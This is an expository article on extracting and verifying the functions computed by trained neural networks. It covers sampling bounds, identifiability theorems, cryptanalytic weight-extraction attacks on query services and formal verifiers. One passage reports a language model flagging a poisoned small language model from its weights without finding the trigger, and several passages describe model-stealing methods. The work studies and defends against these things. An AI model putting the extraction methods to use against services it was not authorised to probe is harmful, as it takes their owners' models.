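# Why the mapping inside a trained neural network is hard to extract or verify, and what interpretability methods can recover

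## What a trained network stores and what it means to extract or verify it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and returns another list, such as the probability that the photograph shows a cat. Engineers choose the general shape of the function, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the constants until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The resulting relation between inputs and outputs is the network's *mapping*. Nobody writes this mapping down, but people who depend on the network may want to know what it is. *Extraction* means recovering the mapping, or a compact description of it, from the network's outputs or constants. *Verification* means establishing that some property of the mapping holds for every input in a stated region, including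 inputs nobody has tried.

### How weights define a function

The building block is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, adds one more constant called a bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A layer is a row of units that all receive the same inputs. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer usually just forms a weighted sum of what reaches it. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write the whole network as a chain of these steps: weighted sums, activation, weighted sums, activation, and so on to the end. The chain gives a definite output for every possible input. (People often say "the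 weights" and mean the biases too.)

Training needs a sample of inputs paired with the outputs that the engineers want. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the desired one for each pair, and the average over the sample is the training error. Backpropagation calculates how quickly the training error would rise or fall with a small change to each weight. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and the two steps repeat, often many thousands of times. Nothing in this process favours a formula that people can read, and the training error does not include inputs outside the sample.

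In practice, a network's performance on new inputs matters most, and the usual theory assumes that these inputs come from the same source as the training examples. Such inputs are *in-distribution*, while inputs from a different source are *out-of-distribution*. The *training region* is the part of the input space from which the training examples came. It may be an interval if the network has one input variable, but its boundary is harder to draw when there are hundreds. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes two readings of the region from the literature. The first defines it as the convex hull of the examples, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In spaces of roughly 100 dimensions or more, almost no new input falls inside that hull, so nearly every prediction counts as extrapolation. The second reading holds that natural data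 lie near a lower-dimensional surface within the input space, so a new photograph on that surface is inside the region even if it is outside the hull. Freeborn thinks both readings are probably right, so a claim about behaviour "outside the training data" is unclear unless it specifies the boundary.

### The formula is already there

A trained network's weights and architecture together are its exact formula, and anyone who has them can compute the output for any input. The common claim that nobody knows this formula is mistaken, but we do lack one short enough for a person to read and reason with.

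Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, describe the difficulty of understanding a trained network in terms of compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, and they argue that any short list would omit much of what strong play needs, because the many minor rules left out add up. They expect the same of networks that recognise objects, since most of the information in the weights came from the world, and much of what there is to know about the world is particular detail, such as everything an adult knows about balloons. This is a conjecture, and they allow that some intermediate language might describe trained networks compactly.

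*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (2024) gives an exact measure of how short a network's description can be. It represents a feed-forward network as a string of symbols that lists the weights and biases, with an abbreviation for repeated stretches, and defines the description length as the length of the shortest string that generates exactly that network. A short string still wouldn't guarantee that anyone could understand it. Lillicrap and Kording note that engineers had compressed image-recognition networks to about 100,000 constants without making them any more readable.

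### A network with three units

The difference between having a formula and knowing what it does shows up in a network small enough to work by hand:

h(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x−1) + ReLU(x−2)

The network has one input, three units and one output. The units switch on when the input reaches 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and the output adds their values with weights 1, −2 and 1.

| Input | Units switched on | h(x) |
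|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | none | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | first | x |
| 1 to 2 | first and second | x − 2(x−1) = 2 − x |
| x above 2 | all three | x − 2(x−1) + (x−2) = 0 |

So h is zero except between 0 and 2, where it rises to 1 and falls back to 0. DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, call this a hat function and show how to build one over any three points on the line.

Suppose someone can only query the network and tries the inputs −5, −1, 3 and 8. All four outputs are zero. A million more queries outside the interval from 0 to 2 would also return zero, and the results would fit the function that is zero everywhere just as well as they fit h. Someone who can see the weights can find the peak at x = 1 directly, because each output weight is the change in slope at the point where its unit switches on. The slope goes from 0 to 1 at x = 0, to −1 at x = 1, and back to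 0 at x = 2.

The same example shows the difference between two measures of error. The *average error* between two functions is the mean size of their difference over some distribution of inputs, and the *uniform error* is the largest difference over all inputs in a region. Between −10 and 10, the zero function differs from h by 0.05 on average and by 1 at the worst point. Replacing h(x) with h(100x), which is also a three-unit network, shrinks the hat to a spike 0.02 wide. The average error then falls to 0.0005, while the uniform error stays at 1.

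Spikes of this kind occur in practice. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU Networks to High Uniform Accuracy Is Intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy one-dimensional function and measured an average error of 0.0028 and a largest error of 0.19, almost seventy times as much. The average is the right measure for many uses, but not for a face-recognition lock that attackers will probe for its worst input, or for a system that will receive inputs from a new source. If the largest error over a region is small, the average error is small under every distribution on that region, but a small average under one distribution gives little assurance about the average under another.

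### Why nobody reads a large network this way

Each unit in h marks a place on the input axis, but in a network with several layers, the point at which a later unit switches on depends on how the earlier layers transformed the input. DeVore and colleagues give the example of a hat function on the interval from 0 to 1, which needs only two units on that interval, with its output fed into another copy of itself. Each additional copy doubles the number of teeth. Twenty layers of two units each produce 524,288 teeth, while the same forty units in a single layer could produce at most forty bends. A ReLU network is linear on each of many pieces of its input space, one piece for each pattern of units on and off, and with m units there can be up to 2^m patterns. Three units allow eight, of which h uses four. For a network with millions of units, a table like the one above would be too large to write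 out.

The count overstates the problem a little, since many patterns never occur and the pieces that do occur are far from independent. The sawtooth with half a million teeth can be described very briefly as folding the interval in half twenty times. But someone has to find that description, because the weights aren't labelled with it. Different weights can also produce the same mapping. Doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the mapping unchanged, and so does swapping two units in a layer.

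Recent attempts to have language models read a network's weights suggest that the network's size is only part of the difficulty. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) describes a network that plays the paddle-and-ball game Breakout. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, wrote its weights directly, without training, and only 815 of the 20,486 are non-zero. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 separately translated the weights into Python, using software to analyse the numbers but without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Two units follow the direction of the ball, four predict where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. A network trained in the ordinary way on such a game has almost no zero weights. When the team trained networks on three games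 of their own design, Astra recovered where things sit on the board but mostly missed how the game works.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found something similar with image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Given every weight as text, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly noticed that one network's output layer divided its ten classes into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. After Ahmed reordered the outputs, the model still found the groups in their new positions, but every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong because it had named the classes from memory of a famous dataset. With the weights scrambled, it still offered that dataset as its best guess. Ahmed saw no sign that it had traced the middle layers. The comparison between the studies is loose because Ahmed's results came mostly from single runs and the model had no tools,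 unlike the two models that decompiled the Breakout network. Still, in both studies, the models read a trained network most reliably at its edges, where weights connect to pixels or class labels, and poorly in between.

### Three questions that people run together

"Do we know what this network computes?" can mean at least three things, and it helps to give them names.

*Match* is whether the network's mapping agrees with the real relation behind the data. *Recovery* is whether someone can reconstruct the mapping from the network's outputs alone. *Restatement* is whether someone who has the weights can write the mapping in a compact form. The distinction between recovery and restatement follows *Hyper-Representations* (2024), which treats examining a network's behaviour and analysing its weights as separate approaches.

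The three answers can differ even for h. Suppose the real relation is zero everywhere and all the training examples lie outside the interval from 0 to 2. The zero function and h then both have zero training error, and training could in principle end at either. If it ends at h, match fails between 0 and 2, and recovery fails for anyone who queries only where the examples were. Restatement succeeds, because h can be written in one line. If the real relation were h itself, match would be perfect and the other two answers would stay the same.

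Recovering a function from samples also depends heavily on what is already known about it. Berner and colleagues note that m samples exactly determine a one-variable polynomial of degree less than m. For ReLU networks, however, they prove that the number of samples needed for a small uniform error grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

Match and restatement get confused most often in science, where researchers train a network on, say, brain recordings or climate data and then explain the network in the hope of explaining the brain or the climate. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, object to the inference. They distinguish reliability, the agreement between a model's predictions and what happens in the world, from *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model does.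 Researchers establish reliability by comparing outcomes, and they establish faithfulness by examining the model. Neither check looks at how the phenomenon itself works, so Oh and Jin conclude that even perfect scores on both would leave open whether the network gets its answers the way nature does. Someone might reply that a model which tracks the world well enough gives us knowledge of it, and for prediction they agree. Their objection concerns claims about mechanism, which in their view need outside support such as independent theory or an experiment on the phenomenon. I̶t̶

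 is a fair restriction, and it applies with full force to the most detailed explanations available. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections that someone claims carries out a particular behaviour, as the six first-layer units of the Breakout network and their outgoing connections steer the paddle. An account of a circuit is more informative than a list of the inputs that mattered, but what it informs us about is the network.

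Verifying a claim about a network requires showing that it holds for every input. No number of queries can prove that h never exceeds 1, because h might spike between any two of them. The four rows of the table do prove it, because the claim holds on each row and the rows cover every input. The 49,189 matching game states are strong evidence that the Python programs are faithful to the Breakout network, but they would verify this only if they were all the states there are, or if someone added a proof for the rest.

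### What theorems, experiments and studies of large models can show

Berner and colleagues prove a bound that applies to every possible method of learning from samples, including methods nobody has invented yet. It is a worst-case bound, meaning that for any method there is at least one network on which it does badly. They leave open whether typical networks are that hard to learn, and prior knowledge about the function might make it possible to avoid the bound.

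Controlled experiments provide evidence about what ordinary training produces, and they let researchers check an explanation against a relation they already know or a mechanism they built. Goworek and colleagues describe Tracr, a program that compiles human-written code into the weights of a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models), so that interpretability methods have a known mechanism to find. Researchers have also tested these methods on planted faults. Reading only the weights, Astra identified a small language model that had been poisoned during training in 10 of 10 runs, but it never found the trigger or described the malicious behaviour. If researchers hadn't known what was planted, they might have mistaken these identifications for an understanding of the fault. Results from small or artificial networks may not carry over to ordinary large ones, and Goworek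 and colleagues say that the relevance of hand-written networks to trained ones still needs to be shown.

Studies of large language models avoid that step because they examine models that people actually use. They can show that a proposed circuit or feature predicts what the model does on the inputs tested, and that changing it changes the output as expected. But nobody has a complete account of how such a model works, so researchers can't measure how much an explanation leaves out.

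## Theorems on what samples reveal about a network's function

Someone who can query a network but cannot see its weights has only a finite list of inputs and outputs. Whether that list determines the network's outputs for all other inputs depends on what is assumed about the network and how many queries are possible. Some theorems show that no feasible number of samples is enough, while others, under different assumptions, show that the outputs determine every weight. Since 2019, researchers have recovered the weights of small networks from queries alone.

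### A peak that every sample misses

Berner and colleagues prove their bound for functions on the unit cube, where each of d input variables lies between 0 and 1. They consider every ReLU network with d inputs, L layers, at most 3d units per layer and weights of limited size. A learning method receives the exact outputs at m points and returns a guess at the whole function. If the guess is to be within ε of the truth at every point of the cube, for every network in this class, then

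m ≥ (Ω / 32d)^d · (1/ε)^d

The constant Ω reflects how steep the networks can be. When each weight may lie between −c and c, Ω = c^L · (3d)^(L−1) / 48. The bound holds even for a method that knows the architecture and the limit on the weights.

The proof relies on a small network that computes a narrow peak around a chosen point. For each of the d input variables, two units together produce a value that is 1 at the point's coordinate and falls with distance from it. A unit in the next layer adds the d values, subtracts d − 1 and applies ReLU. Since no value exceeds 1, the result is positive only if all d values are positive. The output is therefore zero outside a small cube around the point.

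The unit cube can be divided into equal cells, each large enough to hold a peak. If there are more cells than samples, at least one cell contains no sample. A network with a peak in that cell outputs zero at every sample, and so does a network with the same peak turned upside down, so the method must return the same guess for both. The two networks differ by twice the peak's height at its centre, so the guess is wrong by at least the full height for one of them.

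Suppose the function's slope along each axis is at most 10 and we want to rule out peaks of height 0.1. Such a peak can rise and fall within 0.01 of its centre along each axis, so it can fit in a cell of side 0.02. The cube has 50 of these cells along each axis, which in ten dimensions makes 50^10, or about 10^17, cells in total. Each cell needs a sample, which would take about 3,000 years at a million queries per second.

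Networks can be much steeper than this. In a network with 15 inputs, seven layers and weights between −2 and 2, each middle layer can multiply the height of a peak by up to 90. Berner and colleagues note that reaching an error of 1/1024 requires more samples than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, and their formula gives about 10^160. The largest network in this class has only about 11,000 weights and biases.

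The number of samples needed depends heavily on the limit on the weights. If the squares of the weights in each layer may sum to at most c², the theorem holds with Ω = c^L / 24. The same case then needs about 7 × 10^15 samples, and for errors above 1/90 the bound falls below one sample, which makes it uninformative. The bound still grows exponentially with the number of inputs under this stricter limit, but the figure of 10^160 comes from allowing extremely steep networks.

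### Choosing the samples cleverly

Berner and colleagues allow methods to choose each point after receiving all the earlier outputs. This does not help find the peak, because the outputs are all zero until a query lands on it. After nine zeros, a method makes the same tenth query whether or not there is a peak, so it could have fixed the whole list of queries in advance.

Choosing the points at random doesn't avoid the problem either. The proof uses so many cells that at least half contain no sampled points, whichever points the method draws, so the method misses a peak in a randomly chosen cell at least half the time. Measuring the slope at each point as well as the output would not help, because the slope is also zero everywhere outside the peak's cell.

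In the ten-dimensional example, a method can miss a peak and still have a very small average error, because the miss changes the average over the cube by less than 10^−17. Standard results in learning theory show that the number of samples needed for a small average squared error is roughly D/ε², where D measures how varied the class of functions is. For ReLU networks, D grows only polynomially with the size of the network. These results don't limit the computing time, and finding the network that best fits the samples may still be infeasible.

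The largest error can also far exceed the average in ordinary training. In the one-dimensional example described earlier, it was almost seventy times the average even though the target was a smooth function, log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x), so the trained network had gone wrong between samples. Berner and colleagues also drew networks with random weights and trained other networks to imitate them, in 8,640 runs with one or three inputs and between 100 and 100,000 samples. In one run, the largest error was about eleven times the average because the original network had spikes between the samples. With one input, the largest error seemed to level off as the number of samples grew.

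### Complete knowledge of the outputs

The weights of a network are *identifiable* if the available evidence fits only one set of them, apart from changes that leave the mapping the same. Fefferman and Markel (1993), in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, showed that this is true of networks built from tanh units when the output is known for every input. The tanh function is a smooth S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. If two such networks compute the same mapping and both meet some mild conditions, they have the same number of layers, the same number of units in each layer and the same weights, apart from two symmetries. Swapping units within a layer leaves the mapping unchanged, and so does reversing the sign of a unit's bias and of every weight into and out of it, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). A single layer of ten units therefore has 10! · 2^10, or about 3.7 billion,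 equivalent sets of weights.

The conditions exclude networks in which some weights cannot be recovered from the network's outputs. For instance, if two units in a layer have identical incoming weights and biases, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. Fefferman and Markel therefore require, among other things, that no weight is zero and that the biases within a layer differ in absolute value. Networks with randomly chosen weights almost always meet these conditions.

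The proof extends the input from real to complex numbers, where tanh has an infinite row of evenly spaced poles, points at which its value becomes infinite. For a unit in the first layer, the spacing of the poles gives the size of the weight and their position gives the bias, up to sign. Infinitely many poles of the next layer's units crowd around each pole of the first layer, and the same happens at each further layer. The number of levels of crowding gives the network's depth, and the number of separate rows that converge on a point gives the number of units.

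In principle, one could work out a tanh network's whole mapping from its outputs in the training region. Tanh networks compute analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point, and the values of an analytic function on any open region determine its values everywhere else. Extending a function this way is called analytic continuation, and it requires exact values. For example, adding 0.000001·x^20 to a function changes it by at most one millionth between −1 and 1, but by about 1 at x = 2 and by about 3,500 at x = 3. Numerical analysts call a problem ill-conditioned when small errors in the data can cause large errors in the answer, and *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation* (2019) analyzes how severe this effect is for analytic continuation.

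Rounding alone can destroy the information. Consider a network of two tanh units:

b(x) = ½ tanh(100(x − 0.9)) − ½ tanh(100(x − 1.1))

Its output is almost exactly 1 at x = 1. For negative x it is positive but smaller than 10^−78. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so for these inputs a computer rounds both tanh values to −1 and returns exactly zero. Anyone who queries only negative inputs will miss this peak, as they would miss a ReLU peak, even though the theorem guarantees that the exact outputs determine it.

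### Reading a ReLU network from its boundaries

ReLU networks aren't analytic, and the outputs on one linear piece do not determine the outputs on the others. But Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, point out that a network can have exponentially more pieces than weights, so the pieces have to share weights and satisfy equations that link them. In a network with two hidden units and no biases, the output on each piece is a fixed matrix times the input. The matrix for the piece where both units are on is the sum of the matrices for the pieces where only one is on, so any two of these three matrices are enough to calculate the third.

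*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) used the boundaries between the linear pieces of a network's function to recover whole networks. Each unit switches on or off along a boundary in the input space, and the slope of the output changes there. For a unit in the first layer, the boundary is flat (a straight line if there are two inputs), and its equation gives the unit's weights and bias up to a constant factor. A later unit's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. If the two layers are adjacent, the amount of bending gives the weight between the units.

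The algorithm queries the network at points along long random lines and finds each change of slope by repeatedly subdividing the line. At each change, it fits a flat surface to the nearby boundary and tests distant points to see whether the boundary continues without bending. If it does, the unit that produces the boundary belongs to the first layer. The algorithm then follows the remaining boundaries from one crossing to the next to recover the second layer, and repeats the process for deeper layers.

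Rolnick and Körding prove that this procedure recovers the architecture and the weights, up to the reordering and rescaling of units that leave a ReLU network's mapping unchanged. The proof covers all but a negligible set of fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It also requires neighbouring pieces to have different linear formulas, and the boundaries of any two connected units to cross somewhere. Without such a crossing, a unit could be off whenever the unit before it is on, in which case the weight between them would never affect the output and no query could reveal it.

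In experiments, the method recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer in two-layer networks. It needs exact outputs and, according to the paper, would fail if noise were added to them.

### What attackers have recovered since

Cryptographers began working on this problem in 2020, because recovering hidden constants from chosen queries resembles an attack on a cipher. That year, Carlini and colleagues recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters, with about three million queries and less than an hour of computation (recounted in *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025). But their method's running time grew exponentially with the number of units, and in practice attacks stalled at about the third layer.

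Liu and colleagues copied networks of up to eight layers, with eight units in each. Their copies had a relative error of at most 0.00036 on 73% of the input space. They assume a fully connected ReLU network that computes in 64-bit arithmetic, and an attacker who knows the architecture, can submit any input and receives the raw numerical outputs.

The attacker no longer needs to know the architecture. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, guess a layer's width, starting at one unit and adding one at a time, and run part of the attack for each guess. When the guess is correct, the error of a fitted equation drops sharply. In one network, it stayed above 0.0002 until the correct width and then fell to 4 × 10^−13. They recovered every network they tested, including a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs and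 two hidden layers of 64 units. Recovering the digit-recognition network took about 8 million queries, roughly 150 per parameter, and 44 minutes on one server. They put the upper bound on the copy's worst-case output error at about 10^−8, which is much stronger evidence of a match than a low average error.

Many services return only a label, such as "cat", without the numbers behind it. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) describes an attack that uses only labels to copy networks 16 units wide with four or six hidden layers. The copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attack recovers all units except "dead and almost-dead" ones, which never or hardly ever switch on. A narrow peak requires a unit that hardly ever switches on, and random test inputs would rarely reveal that the copy lacks it. Biswas,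 Ojha and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Extraction meets Distillation* that agreement between predictions does not identify a network's parameters.

Biswas and colleagues also found that an attack's success can depend on the type of unit in the network. With privileged access to the network's gradients, hidden activations and parameters, they recovered 51 to 57 units in the deepest hidden layer of their largest synthetic network when it used leaky ReLUs, which pass on a small fraction of a negative input. They recovered none when it used ordinary ReLUs. A plausible reason is that an ordinary ReLU passes on nothing when its input is negative, which hides what the earlier layers are doing.

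These networks are all tiny by current standards. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the fast attacks rely on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on small or simple architectures. They do not work on the larger 16-bit convolutional networks (image networks that reuse the same weights across the picture) in that study. Precision matters because finding a change of slope requires comparing nearly equal outputs, and 16-bit numbers keep only about three significant digits.

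Attackers also need to be able to query any input they like. If they can query only one region, such as the training region, they can't detect a unit that is off throughout it, and they can't separate a unit that is on throughout it from the surrounding linear formula. Liu and colleagues therefore try to recover only the weights that affect the output within the region, and they still miss some. For one eight-layer network, doubling the number of boundary points in the attack from 3,000 to 6,000 reduced the number of weights missed for lack of queries from 11 to 5. More queries of the same kind would not have recovered another eight weights, because each connected an earlier unit to a later unit whose whole boundary lay where the earlier unit was off.

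### How both kinds of theorem can be true

Fefferman and Markel assume that someone knows the exact output for every input, while Berner and colleagues allow only finitely many samples, so their theorems don't conflict. Rolnick and Körding's algorithm is harder to reconcile with Berner and colleagues' bound, because it also works from queries.

Part of the answer is that Rolnick and Körding's theorem excludes the networks in Berner and colleagues' proof. The theorem requires neighbouring pieces to have different formulas. In Berner and colleagues' networks, an entire layer is off everywhere outside the peak, so many neighbouring pieces have the same formula, zero. Rolnick and Körding themselves give a layer that switches off entirely as an example of how the requirement can fail.

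A network can meet the requirement and still contain a narrow peak if the units behind the peak also feed other units. The algorithm will recover the network if it finds the peak's boundary, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that might take. In the ten-dimensional example, a random line parallel to an axis has about one chance in 2 × 10^15 of passing through the peak's cell. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that closed boundaries of this kind may be hard to find with random lines. They consider such boundaries relatively rare, which may well be right, but a worst-case bound must cover even the rare networks that have them.

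Nobody has established how rare they are in practice, although the successful attacks suggest that many small trained networks are not hard to recover. But the researchers could confirm those recoveries because they had the original weights. An outsider who missed a peak would have a copy that agreed with the original on every input they had tried, and would have no reason to suspect an error.

Prior knowledge can make up for missing samples if it rules out peaks. Knowing that the function is a polynomial of low degree is enough, but knowing the architecture isn't, because the bound already takes that into account. A polynomial of degree three in ten variables has 286 coefficients, so 286 well-chosen exact samples determine it everywhere, compared with 10^17 samples if we know only that the function's slopes are at most 10. Low degree also limits the error from noise. If a cubic in one variable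 is off by at most one millionth between −1 and 1, it is off by at most 26 millionths at x = 2, while for a polynomial of degree 20 the error there could exceed 100,000.

Berner and colleagues mention similar results for polynomials with few terms and some other classes of functions. They add that one could fit a polynomial first and then write it as a network, although people train networks very differently in practice. The guarantee also depends entirely on the assumption about the degree. No finite number of samples can confirm that assumption, though a single extra sample can refute it.

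## Theorems and proofs when the weights are known

Someone who has the weights can easily bound the height of the narrow peak without sampling, even though no feasible number of samples can rule the peak out. In the simplest version, the network adds up d values, one per input coordinate x, and subtracts d − 1. Each value is 1 − ReLU(k(x − c)) − ReLU(k(c − x)), where c is the matching coordinate of the peak's centre and k sets the steepness. Since a ReLU is never negative, each value is at most 1 and the sum is at most d, so the output is at most 1 everywhere in the cube.

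The same arithmetic gives useless answers for many other networks, and no known method is fast for all of them.

### Why checking can take exponential time

Within a region of inputs, some ReLUs are on throughout, some are off throughout, and the rest are undecided. If no unit is undecided, the network computes a single linear formula on that region, and standard software quickly finds its largest output. With n undecided units, there are up to 2^n on/off combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units.

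Many of these cases never occur, but no known method is fast for every network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. A verifier solves this problem with output constraints that describe a violation. NP-completeness means that anyone can check a proposed input quickly, but a method that finds one quickly in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

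The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause holds. The network represents true as 1 and false as 0, so "not C" becomes 1 − C. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of a clause's three terms, then 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) is 1 when at least one term is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up these results for all the clauses, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause holds. A fast verifier could therefore solve any 3-SAT puzzle by checking whether the network can reach that total.

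The inputs must also be restricted to 0 or 1, although a network can take any value in between. Katz and colleagues enforce this with the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), which does not work as printed because it also accepts x = ½. The hat function ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) repairs the proof. It is zero at 0 and 1 and positive between them, so requiring it to be zero excludes the values in between.

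### Bounding the outputs over a region

Verifiers avoid most of the cases by first finding a bound that is quick to compute but may be too loose. *Interval bounds* carry the smallest and largest possible values through the network, layer by layer. The upper limit of a weighted sum uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. ReLU then replaces negative limits with zero. The true outputs always lie within the final limits.

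A network that subtracts one of two identical units from the other computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always zero. But if x ranges over [−r, r], each unit ranges over [0, r], and the interval bounds for the difference are [−r, r]. The calculation pairs the largest value of one unit with the smallest value of the other, although no single x produces both. These bounds loosen in proportion to r, and in a deeper network the bounds for later layers are computed from limits that are already too wide.

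*Linear relaxation* tracks how each unit depends on the input. If a unit's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then ReLU(z) is never above the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, and never below αz for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, the line above the first unit is (x + r)/2. With α = ½ for the second unit, the difference is at most (x + r)/2 − x/2 = r/2, so the bounds shrink to [−r/2, r/2], the tightest that any slope gives here. With α = 0 or α = 1 they would still be [−r, r], so good verifiers search for the best slopes.

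*Branching* closes the remaining gap. If we split the region at x = 0, both units are off on one side and the output is 0. On the other side both are on, and the output is x − x = 0. A branch-and-bound verifier computes bounds and, if they are inconclusive, splits an undecided unit into an "on" case and an "off" case, then repeats the process for each case. Fixing one unit often decides others. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the rest.

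Larger regions leave more units undecided, and the cost can rise steeply. Katz and colleagues checked whether one network's decision stayed the same when every input could change by up to δ. At one of their test points the answer was yes for all five values of δ:

| δ | Time to prove (seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.025 | 221 |
| 0.05 | 1,331 |
| 0.075 | 4,344 |
| 0.1 | 14,560 |

A tenfold increase in δ made the proof about 2,400 times slower.

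The difficulty also depends on how the weights express the mapping. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is the zero function, which needs no proof when the function is written as 0. A program called ReluSplitter makes test problems by rewriting a network into one that computes the same mapping but has more undecided units, which makes the same property harder to verify.

### What current verifiers can handle

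Katz and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The system used 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, to replace a two-gigabyte lookup table. One property required a network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay on the safe side of a threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower. Proving it for 41 of the networks took over four and a half days of computing, and the attempts on the other four timed out. For another property, the method found an input where the network disagreed with the table.

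Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branching on graphics processors. It had the best score, alone or tied, on each of these benchmarks:

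| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Inputs | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice is correct in stated encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A safety condition holds in every state | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft part lifetime | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Estimate responds sensibly to changed readings | 62 of 62 |
| Image generator | 500,000–68 million | 5 | Generated image shows the requested distance | 20 of 21 |
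| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 160 of 200 |

"Settled" means the program either proved the property or found a counterexample. For CIFAR-100, it proved 127 properties and refuted 33. These results don't describe networks in general, because the people who proposed the benchmarks chose the properties, and for CIFAR-100 they removed those that a simple method could prove.

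The number of weights in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The largest image generator has about 18 times as many weights as the larger CIFAR-100 classifier, but its five inputs vary only within small ranges. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights and biases, but in some of the questions about it, only a single pixel can change.

Language models remain well outside this range. The competition's language benchmark contains classifiers with a single layer of 128 ReLUs that take a sentence encoded as 30 numbers. A separate language model produces the encoding, and the verifiers do not analyse that model. A successful proof covers a box around the encodings of known rewordings of a sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

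A claimed proof also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, but there is no equally simple way to check that no counterexample exists. Eight of the 13 programs in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed program gave 94. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check. They also point out that many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

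### One input or the whole domain

Most of the image results are *local guarantees* that the network gives the same label to every input within a distance δ of one image. A CIFAR image has 3,072 numbers, and if each may change by 2/255 of its full range, the guarantee covers at most about 10^−5,543 of the input space. This fraction makes the guarantee look weaker than it is, because most of the space is visual noise that no camera would produce. Still, the proof does not extend to a new image, so an engineer must run the verifier again for each one or use a test set to estimate how often it will succeed on images from the same source.

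A *whole-domain guarantee* covers every input the system could receive. The Cersyve networks, which have at most six inputs, come from control problems in which a safety condition must hold in every state within fixed limits. The best verifiers proved this for six networks and refuted it for the other six. For photographs, the property is hard even to state, because nobody has a formula for the set of images that show a cat.

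Local robustness cannot hold across the whole domain of a continuous network that uses more than one label, because inputs on either side of a boundary can be arbitrarily close together and still receive different labels. Katz and colleagues therefore compare scores instead, requiring that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each output score differs by at most ε. To check this, the verifier needs two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and it can no longer confine the search to a small region. In 2017 they could prove this property only for small networks.

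### Training networks to be verifiable

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and the competition shows that many trained networks are far easier to verify than 2^n cases would suggest. Engineers can also make networks easier to verify through *certified training*, which penalizes loose bounds around the training examples and also makes the finished network more robust.

This works, but it lowers accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier resolved about 95% of the 60,000 cases. For a CIFAR-10 network that had to withstand changes of 2/255 per pixel, ordinary accuracy was 83.5%, and the verifier proved that the label stayed correct under every allowed change for 66.0% of the images. When the same design had to withstand changes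 of 8/255, these figures fell to 57.2% and 35.5%.

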